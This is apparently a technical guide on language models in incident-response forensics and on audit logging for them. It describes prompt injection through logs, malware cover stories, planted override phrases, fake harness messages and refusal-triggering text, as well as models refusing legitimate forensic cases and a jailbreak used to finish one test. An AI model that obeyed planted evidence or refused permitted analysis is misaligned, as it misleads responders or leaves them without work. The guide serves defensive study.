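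*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that could request commands on cloud systems. The agents received logs containing planted text that looked like repair instructions. An ordinary user could get such text into a log by entering it in a form and causing an error. Eight models each received 32 planted texts five times, and the test software intercepted their commands so that nothing ran. Llama 3.3 70B requested the planted command in 86% of trials, GPT-4o in 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

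The open-weight models in the test ranged from 12% for Kimi K2.5 to 86% for Llama, so the choice of a local model matters a lot. Llama's score is partly due to a general tendency to run commands, since it also requested dangerous ones in 44% of trials with harmless logs. GPT-4o resisted an obvious planted text in all five trials, but obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure five times out of five.

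Models sometimes acted unsafely even when they recognised an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72% of trials but requested other dangerous commands in 19%. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the obviously malicious part of one command and then tried to run the rest.

These models are now fairly old. Neither log experiment included GLM-5.2, and CAISI tested it only on office data, so its behaviour on hostile logs is still unknown.

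### Evidence that misleads without instructions

An attacker can also mislead a model without telling it to do anything. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) left the working code of malicious Windows programs unchanged but added a cover story describing each program as part of a security product. Real security products watch processes and capture screens, so the story gave the programs' suspicious features an innocent explanation.

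Gemini 2.5 Pro initially recognised 35 of 50 programs as malicious. With the cover story added, it rated 30 of those 35 benign, whereas a blunt planted command changed none of them to benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rated none of the 35 benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them less than malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way.

The figure for GPT-5.5 Pro overstates the attack's effect. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs by Gemini's original ratings, and GPT-5.5 Pro had rated nine of its 25 merely suspicious before the attack. Still, the other downgrades could help an attacker, because analysts usually examine the most serious alerts first.

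The story worked less well on Linux malware, where Gemini changed its rating to benign for 16 of 40 programs. Many of the programs looked like software for hijacking small connected devices, which a cover story about a security product would not explain. To work well, a cover story has to fit the evidence, which also makes it harder to recognise as a lie.

Intruders can also leave misleading traces without using AI-specific techniques. They can change a file's timestamp or leave another group's tools behind, and human analysts have long had to allow for both. A trace can mislead even when the intruder doesn't intend it to, as when harmless test code at Hugging Face looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

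Defenders create misleading traces too. SANS recommends planting fake credentials and systems to slow down and expose AI attackers. Without information about these decoys, a forensic model could report a fake password as a serious loss. The case lead should check the model's findings against a list of the decoys and keep that list out of the case files, where an intruder could find it.

### Malware that addresses AI analysts

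Early attempts were crude. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware uploaded to a public scanning service in June 2025. The malware contained a command to ignore previous instructions and report no malware. The command failed against both OpenAI models the company tried, o3 and GPT-4.1.

Malware authors kept trying this technique. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traced it for Cisco Talos through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The first family included a comment that described the script as only generating prime numbers. At least four other actors copied the comment word for word into their own scripts.

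In Talos's tests, the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman argues that text meant to steer a model is always detectable, because the model has to be able to read it. That is true of a direct message to an AI analyst, which a legitimate program has no reason to contain. A false product description is just as readable, but legitimate programs also contain product descriptions, so finding one doesn't reveal an attack.

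Some malware tries to stop AI models from analyzing it. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions and full disks. The messages imitate the format of a harness, apparently to make the model end its analysis. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea, but did not measure how often the messages work.

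Attackers can also provoke guardrail lockout on purpose. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contains a request for help building a nuclear weapon, intended to make an AI scanner refuse before it reaches the malicious code. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* quotes a description of spyware that used a similar trick, placing forbidden topics and fake instructions ahead of the real program.

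A self-run model may refuse such a request too, as GLM-5.2 usually did in CAISI's tests. The harness should therefore treat a refusal as an unfinished analysis and keep the alert open. It should do the same when a file is too long for the model to read in full. ESET also reports a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window.

### Marking and filtering text

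The easiest defence is to label evidence as untrusted or add a warning to the prompt. Santos-Grueiro tested labelling with two models and 20 small programs, each of which had a clean version and a version with planted text. Without labels, the models proposed an unsafe action from the planted text in 35 of 40 cases, and never did so with the clean versions.

The table compares this result with similar defences in the other experiments. For the log experiments, it shows the most successful attack on summaries and the most vulnerable agent. Shah added an instruction not to carry out repairs, while the others told the model to distrust the evidence or marked the evidence as data.

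| Experiment | What counts as a successful attack | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | The summary omits or plays down an attack | 96% | 75% |
| Shah | The model requests the planted command | 86% | 30% |
| Choi and colleagues | Gemini rates malware as benign | 83% | 43% |
| Santos-Grueiro | The model proposes the planted unsafe action | 88% | 38% |

Shah's instruction brought the other seven models to 2% or less, so it is well worth including. But the remaining failures are too common to rely on wording alone, especially when the team wants a judgement rather than an action.

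A filter can remove suspicious phrases before the model reads them. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, adding a keyword filter alongside the labels reduced the success rate of the most successful attack on summaries from 75% to 27%. But the team must keep the unfiltered original, because the planted text may show what the intruder wanted to hide.

Shah found that Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 texts planted in logs and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside the logs. Scanning each log field separately might therefore catch more, but it would require many more scans. Filters can also miss text hidden in programs. Santos-Grueiro reports that earlier researchers found ways past both a list of text patterns and a neural classifier.

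### Separating reading from acting

A stronger design gives one model the evidence but no tools, and lets a second model choose actions without seeing the raw evidence. The first model fills in a fixed form with items such as an account, a time and a line number. A planted sentence cannot pass through a field that accepts only a time, but it could pass through a filename field, so the harness should replace each filename with a reference number before the second model sees the form.

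This takes at least two model calls, and the acting model may miss an important detail that did not fit the form. It also doesn't correct wrong findings. If the reading model reports that a compromised server is clean, nothing prompts the acting model to investigate further.

Ordinary software can also check the proposed actions. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, the model still made 15 unsafe proposals with labelling in place. Fixed rules outside the model blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 legitimate requests from analysts. The result is encouraging, but the tests used a small set of tools, and rules would be much harder to write for an agent with a general command line.

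### Checking claims against the evidence

A deterministic parser is an ordinary program that extracts the same fields from the same file every time. It treats a planted instruction like any other text. Choi and colleagues recommend using such software to check a program's digital signature, so that the model receives the result of the check instead of relying on the program's own description of its maker.

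Someone has to write and maintain a parser for each format, and teams often use a language model because no parser exists. A parser also copies any false information in the data. It can extract a username that says the server is clean, but it cannot check whether that is true.

Linking each claim to the raw evidence lets an analyst check its source. AppliedIR's Valhuntir toolkit rejects a finding with no supporting record. Santos-Grueiro also sets rules for what each kind of evidence can support. A phrase inside a program shows only that the phrase is there, so a claim that the program steals passwords needs suitable code or recorded behaviour to support it. Ordinary software then writes the final report from the accepted claims, so the model cannot reinsert a rejected claim.

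These rules take effort to write, and the resulting reports may be rather stiff. Links also don't help catch omissions, because if the model omits an attack, there is no claim to check.

A second method of analysis can reveal an omission only if it draws on different evidence. Santos-Grueiro analysed test programs with three common tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr. A false statement planted in a program could appear in the output of all three and look like independent confirmation. A rule that counted each output separately accepted the false claim in all 32 test reports. When the rule grouped outputs by their origin in the program, it accepted none of the false claims and kept all 32 well-supported ones. The grouping depends on accurate records of where each output came from.

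A second language model reading the same log may be misled by the same note. A better check for the hospital would be the firewall's record of the billing server's connections, provided the intruder had not reached the firewall. Running a suspicious program on an isolated test machine is another option, but it takes time, and some malware hides its behaviour there. The sample that Check Point Research studied looked for signs of a virtual machine, a common kind of test environment.

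### Human review

AppliedIR treats human review of every finding as Valhuntir's main protection against hostile evidence. Reviewers can judge whether a finding makes sense and notice that a message supposedly from IT came from a stranger. But they cannot read everything in a large case, and if they read only the model's summary, they may miss what the attacker caused the model to leave out.

Reviewers therefore need to check some of the alerts the model dismissed. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite specific fields whenever it judges something benign, and that it never advise inaction without evidence that software can check. A stricter rule would let the model raise an alert's priority but require a person to lower it. With thousands of alerts a day, this would take up much of the time the model was meant to save. A team could keep the strict rule for its most important machines,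 such as the server that holds patient records, and check a random sample of dismissed alerts from the rest.

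## Recording what the model does

A reviewer can check a finding only if the system has kept a record of how the model reached it. Suppose that a year after the intrusion, a lawyer asks the hospital why it took the billing server offline. By then the analyst may have left and the team may have replaced the model. The log has to show who queried the model, what text the model received, which tool call it requested and what ran. It also has to identify the file or machine involved, the credential used, the result and anyone who approved the call.

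Ordinary logs record only part of what an audit needs. A database log might show that the forensic account read 14 login records at 03:10, but not which analyst wanted them or for which case. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that auditing an agent means linking what the user wanted, what authority the user passed on, what the system permitted and what the agent did.

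### A sample record

The table shows what the hospital could record about the analyst's search for the contractor's other logins. The values are examples.

| Field | Example | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Call, case and time | Call 42, case H-17, 03:10:07 UTC | Harness |
| Person and question | Night-shift analyst; "Where else did this account log in?" | Harness |
| Model | GLM-5.2, 4-bit version, with repository revision and file digests | Harness |
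| Harness and prompt versions | Harness 3.2, prompt 18 | Harness |
| What the model saw | Digest of the full input, and where the team stores it | Harness |
| Requested call | Login search, contractor's account, 00:00 to 06:00 | Harness |
| Decision | Allowed; no approval needed for a read-only search | Harness |
| Credential | Number C-881, read-only, valid for five minutes | Credential broker |
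| Executed call and target | Same search, on evidence item 7 (a copy of the login records) | Search service |
| Result | 14 entries, with a digest of the output | Search service |
| Passed to the model | All 14 entries | Harness |

The record needs all the version numbers because changing any component can change the answer. A new prompt might include an instruction to ignore failed logins, and a new harness might shorten long results. The record identifies the credential only by a number, since an intruder who obtained a log of working credentials could use them.

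The log needs separate fields for a tool's result and the text passed to the model because the two can differ. AppliedIR's Valhuntir toolkit, for example, caps large outputs. If a search finds 5,000 logins and the model receives the first 500, a reader of the log needs to know that the model did not receive the rest.

When a tool call needs approval, the log should record the approver's name, the time and what the approver saw on the screen. EC-Council's *Incident Response Template AI Aware IR Framework* (2026), a report form from a security training body, has separate entries for automated actions, actions an analyst approved and decisions passed to someone more senior. It also has a place to note whether AI was involved and in what role. A team with good logs can use them to fill in the form instead of relying on memory.

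### Requested and executed calls

If the harness blocks a tool call or the tool fails, the model may still write in its summary that it searched the payroll server, and a reader who has only the conversation might believe it. Hugging Face's investigators had a similar problem with the intruder's "dry run" commands.

A call can also run without any request from the model. An intruder who steals the harness's credential could query the evidence directly, and the conversation would contain no sign of it. The search service's own log would include the extra query, and a simple program could find it by comparing that log with the requests in the conversation.

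This comparison works only if different components write the two lists. The May version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, has tools and services record each request as they observe it, "not as reported by the Agent." An agent's own records can still be useful, but an outsider has little reason to accept them as proof. The open-source investigation tool agentdfir applies the same idea by checking an AI agent's transcript against the operating system's logs.

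The timing of a record also matters. In *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft log format for agents, Sharif (2026) points out that a refusal logged only afterwards does not show that anything stopped the call. For risky actions, the format therefore requires one record of the decision before the call and another of the outcome after it. The two records must contain the same details or be linked.

Writing the first record before the tool runs also helps after a crash. If the server fails during a call, the record of the decision survives without a result, so an investigator knows the call may have run. As AppliedIR describes it, Valhuntir writes the audit entry last, after it runs the tool and processes the output. A crash before that point could leave no entry for a tool that had already run.

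### The model's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this text in the same way as the rest of their output, so it may leave out something that influenced the answer or give a sensible reason that played no part in it.

At the hospital, the model might write that it labeled the billing server clean because the connections resembled software updates. But the intruder's planted note, which the explanation does not mention, could have been the real influence. The analyst can test this by removing the note from the input and running the question again several times. If the model now usually reports an infection, the note probably caused the mistake. This test provides much better evidence than the explanation, and the analyst can run it only because the log contains the full input.

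The model's written reasoning is still worth saving because it can suggest which records to check and may expose an obvious error. Valhuntir lets the model log its reasoning at decision points, and Sharif's format has a field for a digest of it. Either could help show what the model wrote at the time, but neither can show that the written reasons produced the decision.

### How a hash chain detects changes

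Someone who misuses the system may want to alter the log afterwards. A hash chain makes this easier to detect by calculating a digest for each record from the record itself and the digest before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the record, h_(i-1) is the previous digest, || joins the two, and H is the hash function that produces the digest. Real systems typically use SHA-256, whose digests are too long to calculate by hand. In a simplified version, each record is the number of entries a search returned, and H multiplies the previous digest by 31, adds the new number and keeps the last three digits.

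Suppose three searches returned 14, 3 and 52 entries. Starting from zero:

- h_1 = 31 × 0 + 14 = 14
- h_2 = 31 × 14 + 3 = 437
- h_3 = 31 × 437 + 52 = 13,599, which leaves 599

If someone changes the second record from 3 to 0 to hide what the search found, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 434 for the second digest instead of the stored 437. If that person has also replaced the second digest, the auditor still finds a mismatch in the third, which comes to 506 instead of 599.

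The culprit can avoid this by deleting the third record and its digest before anyone checks. If the second record is unchanged, the remaining digests, 14 and 437, are correct, so the shorter log passes every test. A culprit with full control could also keep all three records, falsify the second and recalculate every digest from that point on. TYPO3's *Audit evidence*, which documents an audit log in a web publishing system, calls such a rebuilt chain "perfectly self-consistent."

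The remedy is to store the latest digest and the number of records where an attacker cannot reach them. If another department holds a note that the log had three records and ended in 599, neither the shortened log nor the rebuilt one will match it. According to the documentation for arcaeon-ledger, a small logging tool, the longest gap between such notes matters more than the average, since an attacker can choose when to act. If a hospital saves the digest every hour during the day but never at night, an attacker could delete the night's records before the morning save without being detected.

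An air-gapped system cannot send its digests to an outside service. Sparysh has drafted a compact log format, PALA-1, for systems that cannot reach an outside witness. More simply, a forensic team could have someone copy the latest digest into a paper custody book at the end of each shift, then lock the book in another office.

A software update can change the order of a record's fields, which changes its digest but not its meaning and can cause a false alarm. Sharif's format therefore fixes one exact way of writing each record before hashing. It also stores each record's digest in the next record, so nothing protects the last record until another follows, and a change to it could be missed. An auditor should check that the session ended properly and that someone signed its closing record.

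### Write-once storage and digital signatures

A hash chain can reveal a change to a record but cannot prevent one. Write-once storage can prevent changes by blocking edits and deletions until a set date. This is probably the most useful protection for a small team, since it works even if nobody checks the chain. However, it also preserves false records, including any sent by an intruder who controls the harness, and it cannot show who wrote them. An administrator may also be able to shorten the retention period or destroy the disks, so the person who runs the storage should not be the person who runs the model.

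The harness can digitally sign each record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one, so an outside expert could verify the hospital's records without receiving any secret. A signature doesn't stop someone from deleting the record or signing a false one with a stolen key. MCP Tool Shop, an open-source project whose software signs records, requires one exact way of writing the data, because otherwise two copies with the same meaning could have different signatures.

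The two methods work well together. A separate service signs each record and sends it to write-once storage. Kühlewind and Birkholz add two protections, attestation and a transparency log. Attestation provides evidence of which software produced the record and how it was configured at the time. A transparency log is an append-only register that issues a receipt for each entry, so nobody can later deny that the record existed. Forensic teams should send only digests to an outside register, because the records themselves contain evidence.

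Signing and chaining the model's answers doesn't make them true. If the model reports a login that never happened, the hospital can prove only that the model reported it.

### Valhuntir's audit files and provenance tiers

Valhuntir keeps an audit folder for each case, with a separate file for each group of tools. According to AppliedIR's older documentation, every tool call through its servers adds an entry with the tool's name and arguments, the time, the examiner and the case. Later documentation also lists a summary of the result. Each entry has a unique ID, such as "sift-steve-20260124-042", made up of the tool group, examiner, date and sequence number. The numbering continues after a restart, so a missing entry in the middle leaves a gap.

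The documentation describes no hash chain across these files and lists no model or prompt versions among the fields. A team using Valhuntir would have to add both, or at least regularly copy the files to storage that the forensic workstation cannot change. For Claude Code only, the installer adds a program that records each terminal command and its output in a separate file.

When the model records a finding, it has to cite the numbers of the entries that support it. The software looks up the numbers and assigns the finding to one of four tiers.

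| Tier | Where the supporting record comes from | AppliedIR's description |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | The log of Valhuntir's own tool servers | System-witnessed |
| HOOK | The recorder for Claude Code's terminal | Framework-witnessed |
| SHELL | Commands that the model lists itself | Self-reported |
| NONE | No record | Rejected |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect models to tools. The order of the tiers is sensible because a server's record of a command is better evidence than the model's own account. But a tier shows only where the record came from, so a finding still gets the highest tier if the model runs a real search, cites it correctly and misreads the output. AppliedIR recommends attaching the source file, the command and the raw output to the finding so that an examiner can notice such a mistake.

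A separate "grounding" score measures whether the investigation consulted reference sources, such as a database of normal Windows files. The score is a useful prompt to check one's work, but consulting two or more sources earns the top score whether or not they support the finding.

The agents in SANS's "Find Evil!" contest took a similar approach. SANS reports that the winning agent, Mulder, logged 773 tool calls in one run across 11 systems and 120 gigabytes of evidence, and that it can record a finding only if the finding traces back to a real artifact. Few people will read 773 entries in order, but links from findings to entries let a reviewer start with the conclusions that matter and work backwards, while a program checks the whole log for gaps and unexplained calls.

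### What an approval tag proves

When an examiner approves a draft finding, Valhuntir uses HMAC to compute a tag from the finding's text and a secret key. Nobody without the key can compute the right tag for an altered text.

The software derives the key from the examiner's password, using 600,000 rounds of a function called PBKDF2. The rounds hardly delay an examiner who types the password once, but they slow down an attacker who tries millions of guesses. A very weak password can still be guessed, and the minimum length is only eight characters. Valhuntir stores the tags outside the case folder, where Claude Code's terminal commands cannot change them.

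A valid tag shows that someone with the password, or the key made from it, approved this exact text. The tag covers a finding's observation (what the evidence contains) and interpretation (what that might mean), and a timeline event's description. According to AppliedIR, it does not cover a finding's confidence rating or the separate field for an event's time. If someone changed the contractor's login from 01:50 to 03:50 in that field, the tag could remain valid unless the description also gave the time. Valhuntir's second check, which compares two files using ordinary digests, might catch the change, but anyone able to rewrite both files could recalculate the digests.

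The tag is also awkward to use in a dispute. An auditor cannot verify it without the examiner's password, and anyone who has the password can create new tags. The examiner could alter a finding months later and tag it again. When an examiner changes passwords, the software re-signs all the old entries with the new key, so a tag doesn't prove when the approval happened. If the examiner leaves and nobody else knows the password, the team can no longer run the full check. A digital signature made with a hardware key would avoid the shared secret, and an outside timestamp would fix the date.

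Above all, a tag does not prove that the examiner read the finding. On Valhuntir's review page, the examiner presses one key to approve an item and another to move to the next, then enters the password to commit the decisions. Someone could approve fifty findings in a minute, and all fifty tags would be valid. Recording how long each finding stayed open would expose the worst cases, though an examiner can leave a finding open without reading it. A short note in the examiner's own words, naming the log line they checked, is better evidence, and writing one for each of the few findings that a decision depends on takes little time.

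### Chain of custody

When a model analyses the evidence, the custody record must cover that analysis as well as the original evidence and its copies, so that a reader can trace a sentence in the report back to the disk it is based on. Each finding cites a tool call, each call cites a numbered copy, and the custody record connects that copy to the original. Every link uses an identifier and a digest.

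Valhuntir supports part of this. It computes a digest when someone registers an evidence file, logs access to the evidence and rejects findings based on unregistered files. AppliedIR nevertheless tells users never to put original evidence on the system, and notes that proper custody depends on procedures outside the system. No software log can show who carried a disk from the server room to the laboratory, or whether it was left in a car overnight.

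The model's output needs a label that separates it from the evidence. A timeline written by a model is an interpretation, even if every line cites a source. SANS takes this view of Protocol SIFT, its research project on AI-assisted forensics, and says that a trained responder has to validate the findings and report conclusions based on "human-verified facts." How courts treat such material is a separate legal question, but a report that mixes log lines with a model's guesses will be hard to defend anywhere.

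### Repeating an analysis

Unlike an ordinary forensic tool, a language model may give a different answer each time it reads the same file, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. A team can turn this randomness off, but the answers can still differ. A busy server processes several requests together, which can change the order of its arithmetic and produce tiny rounding differences. Occasionally one of these changes a word, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

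It is best to repeat the tool calls and the model's analysis separately, starting with the tool calls, which don't need the model. A program can rerun the logged searches on the same copies and compare the digests of the results. These should match exactly if the tools are deterministic and the output contains nothing like a new timestamp. If they don't match, the evidence or the software has changed, and the team should find out what changed before looking at the model.

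To repeat the model's part, the team loads the same weights, harness, prompt and settings, supplies the saved input and runs the question several times. It should compare the findings rather than the wording. If the contractor's login appears in all ten runs and a second compromised account appears in only three, the second account needs closer checking. A finding that appears in every run could still be wrong, because the same planted note could mislead the model every time.

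The log has to keep the model's input, including search results, as well as its settings, because a search of a threat list may return a different answer next month. SANS reports that a judge in its contest reproduced one finalist's claim from a fresh copy of the software in less than a minute. Repeating a real case a year later is harder because the people and machines may have changed, although an organization that runs its own model can at least keep the same weights.

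### Draft standards

Sharif's format and Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture are both Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. These drafts expire after six months unless updated. In July 2026, the IETF declined to hold the meeting on this subject requested in Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, so it will probably not publish a common format soon.

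*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, had reached its final draft. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the international standard includes requirements and an information model for logging events. It covers AI systems in general, so a forensic team will still need its own fields for evidence items and custody.

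Sharif's draft includes tables that match its fields to laws and standards, but a team should not rely on them. The draft describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, whereas *Artificial intelligence*, the project page from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a standard on logging. The draft's technical ideas are more useful, particularly the separate records before and after a call, and a team can adopt them without waiting for a standard.

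### Protecting the log

A complete log repeats the most sensitive parts of the evidence, including passwords and exploit code. An intruder who is still in the network could also use it to learn what the investigators know. The log therefore needs at least as much protection as the case files and should be stored on a separate machine with its own accounts.

Most people who check the log don't need to read all of it. An auditor can verify a hash chain from its digests without seeing the evidence. Sparysh's format separates the right to verify a log from the right to read it, and Sharif's keeps raw inputs and outputs out of the audit records. An organisation that needs them can store them elsewhere, with stricter access. Forensic work needs this second store because nobody can repeat an analysis from a digest.

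A digest does not always hide the data, because someone can easily recover a name or a short password by hashing likely guesses until one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the team keeps that value with the restricted content.

It is safer to seal the full log and redact a copy for most readers. If the harness removes secrets before it writes the log, it may destroy the evidence of what the model saw. Removing them later means the log no longer matches its digests. In the copy, a label such as "password 12" replaces each secret. Using the same label each time lets an analyst see that the intruder tried one password on four machines without learning what it was. The log also contains the attacker's planted text, which may influence another model asked to summarize it.

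Sharif recommends keeping records for at least 12 months after a session ends for high-risk systems, and six months for others. Those periods may be too short for intrusions, which victims sometimes discover long after they begin. A team could instead start the retention period when the case closes, and keep records of routine sessions that led to no case for a much shorter time.

When a record must be deleted early, for example because it contains personal data, Sharif's format replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the old record's digest so that the chain can still be verified. A culprit could misuse this to hide a record, and the old signature wouldn't expose the misuse because it covered the deleted text. Each deletion therefore needs a new signed entry stating who authorised the deletion and why.

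If the organisation expects a lawsuit or an official investigation, its lawyers may impose a legal hold, which suspends deletion of anything relevant. The main danger is automatic deletion, because the log server will keep clearing old records until someone changes its settings. The hold should cover the restricted content and the keys needed to read it, as well as the harness, the prompts and the model's weights. The compressed version of GLM-5.2 fits on an ordinary external drive, so teams needn't delete the old weights after an upgrade to save space.

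## Testing the deployment before an incident

A team can use logs to trace how a model reached a wrong finding, but it should know before an intrusion how often to expect one. Published benchmarks give a rough estimate, but the team has to test its own model, harness and staff on cases whose answers it already knows to get a better one.

### Benchmark results

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the public test closest to a real investigation. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, broke into ten of their own cloud servers and saved a copy of each disk. An agent received the copy and the alerts from a security product, and had to report what had happened and write a plan for repairing the damage. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions had set off an alert, so the agent had to find the rest on the disk.

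The researchers tested 23 models with the same harness. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of the available points.

| Model | Type | Finding problems | Planning repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hosted | 79.0 | 65.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 76.3 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 73.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 70.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 54.8 | 31.5 |

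The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 cover only nine of the ten servers. The model refused every attempt at the tenth, which a self-spreading software package had infected. If the refusal counts as zero, its score falls to 71.1 for finding problems, behind GLM-5.1, and to 59.2 for planning repairs, level with GLM-5.1. A responder would care about these lower figures, since a refused case produces no report.

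No model found and repaired everything on any server. The repair plans usually began well, for example by stopping a malicious process, but often left out changing the stolen passwords or checking that the business's own services still worked. Models were also worse at finding persistence, the hidden changes that let an intruder return after a restart or a clean-up. They scored an average of 59% for this, compared with 75% for finding malicious files, processes and addresses. A conventional scanner scored 2% for persistence, so even a mediocre model would help a team that relies on scanning.

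Alibaba makes the Qwen models, which did well in the test. However, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI graded the reports. A human expert regraded a sample without seeing the models' scores and was within one point of those scores 98% of the time.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 25 exercises from platforms that train junior analysts, with 229 questions about network traffic, computer memory, malware and phishing. The model answered an average of 82% of the questions in each exercise correctly, but got every answer right in only eight of the 25. Because each exercise has about nine questions, a model can answer most questions correctly and still make a mistake in most exercises. It also did much worse on harder material, scoring 87% on easy memory exercises and 33% on the hard one.

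GPT-5 came close behind, with 81% of the questions and five complete exercises. But it rejected some of the material as a policy violation. The researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, to make it finish, and a hospital's incident plan should not depend on doing that.

### False alarms and wrong indicators

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logs of harmless activity as well as logs of attacks, because a model that flags everything as malicious will find every attack. Some of the logs came from a large public dataset by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the alert-sorting task on these logs, all five models recognised all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 8% of the harmless pieces of log as malicious, Llama 4 Maverick 17% and Gemini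 2.5 Pro 80%.

Each piece had up to 400 lines, so a million lines of harmless log would make 2,500 pieces. At GPT-5's rate, about 200 of them would raise a false alarm. The test is meant for short stretches of log around an existing alert, which is a much better use of such a model than having it read everything.

The models did worse at finding lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one machine to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash found seven of the 19 instances in the DARPA logs, and GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick found one each.

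The retrieval study by Cadet and colleagues also measured precision, the share of a model's answers that were in the reference solution. On questions with several correct answers, precision was 76% for Claude Sonnet 4, 75% for DeepSeek V3, 65% for the local Llama 3.1 70B and 30% for Cisco's small security model. These figures are probably a little low, because the reference solutions listed only confirmed indicators and some of the extra answers were reasonable suspicions.

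Other answers were plainly wrong. When asked for the address of an attacker's command-and-control server, GPT-5.2 gave the right one and four more, including two that belonged to Microsoft and its cloud service. All five addresses were in the logs, so the model had not invented any of them, but a hospital that blocked all five could still have lost access to its email.

### Local and hosted models

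These studies differ on how far local models lag behind hosted ones. In the exercises for junior analysts, the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, answered 49% of the questions and the largest Llama 3.1 model answered 23%. On Wang and colleagues' servers, GLM-5.1 nearly matched the best hosted model. The most likely reason is that GLM-5.1 is much newer, though the tasks also differed.

A team comparing models should separately score questions whose evidence lies in several sources, because an overall average can hide a large gap on them. In Cadet and colleagues' malware cases, Llama 3.1 70B was not far behind Claude Sonnet 4 overall, but on these questions Llama found 56% and Claude 89%. Such questions are the main reason for using a language model.

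All of these models now have successors, and the rankings have probably changed. Two other often-cited benchmarks, CyberSOCEval and ExCyTIn-Bench, cover narrower work, and neither gives the model the disk of a compromised machine. According to Wang and colleagues, CyberSOCEval tests how well a model understands malware analyses and threat reports, and ExCyTIn-Bench tests how well it reasons over alerts and logs.

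Comparisons with people are harder to find. Wang and colleagues compared the models with a scanner. In their main results, Jajodia and colleagues compared models only with each other, although the exercises come from courses for human analysts. A team that wants to know whether the model is better than its own staff will have to test both.

### Replaying a closed case

In a replay, the team gives the model the evidence from an old investigation and compares its findings with the known answers. A private case is better than a published one because the model may have read the published solution in training. Jajodia and colleagues reworded their exercises and renamed the files to reduce this risk but could not rule it out.

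Two analysts first write an answer key. It lists how the intruder got in, the machines and accounts involved, the order of events and the indicators of compromise. It should also list harmless events that looked suspicious at the time. If the analysts cannot agree on an item, they do not score it.

Test questions should not reveal any of the answer, because nobody knows it in advance in a real incident. For example, "Which address carried out the port scan?" reveals that a scan took place. Jajodia and colleagues changed such questions to ask first whether there was any evidence of a scan.

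The test cases should include at least one in which nothing happened, to measure false alarms. They should also include confusing material of the kind attackers leave behind. SANS reports that Hugging Face's responders had to work through records full of the attacking agents' monologues, and investigators may encounter similar material again.

The model then analyses each case ten times with the same settings. An analyst who did not work on the original investigation analyses the case once without the model, under the same time limit. This gives the team a human score, though one analyst on one case is a very rough measure.

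The table shows what the team could count and what the hospital from the earlier example might require. The pass marks are examples, and another organisation could reasonably choose different ones.

| Measure | How to count it | Example pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of the model's findings that the evidence supports | At least 90% |
| Omissions | Share of the answer key that the model missed | No more than the analyst missed, and never the way in |
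| Invented indicators | Addresses, hashes or accounts that appear nowhere in the evidence | None in 300 |
| Refusals | Requests that produced no usable answer | None from the local model |
| Repeatability | How many of the ten runs included each important finding | At least nine |

The team has to set these marks before the first run. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever score the model gets, especially after spending a lot on hardware. It also helps if someone who didn't build the system sets them.

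Scoring takes judgement because the answer key may be wrong. In one of Cadet and colleagues' cases, the system reported an attacker's domain that was missing from the published solution, and a manual check confirmed the finding. Someone should check each unexpected finding against the evidence before marking it as an error.

A program can check for invented indicators by searching the evidence for each address or hash the model lists. A person still has to review any that the program cannot find, since the model may have decoded a value that appears in the logs only in encoded form. Real addresses with the wrong label, such as the Microsoft ones, count against correctness, but this search will not catch them.

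Another language model can help grade long reports, as in Wang and colleagues' study, but a model should not grade its own work. If the old case contains real secrets, the grader must also run locally.

### How many trials are enough

If the model lists 150 indicators in the replays and invents none of them, its true rate of invention could still be above zero, because that result may be due to chance.

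If the model invents a share p of its indicators and each one is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no invention in n indicators is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean result happen only one time in twenty:

- (1 − p)^150 = 0.05
- 1 − p = 0.05^(1/150) = 0.980
- p = 0.020, or about 2%

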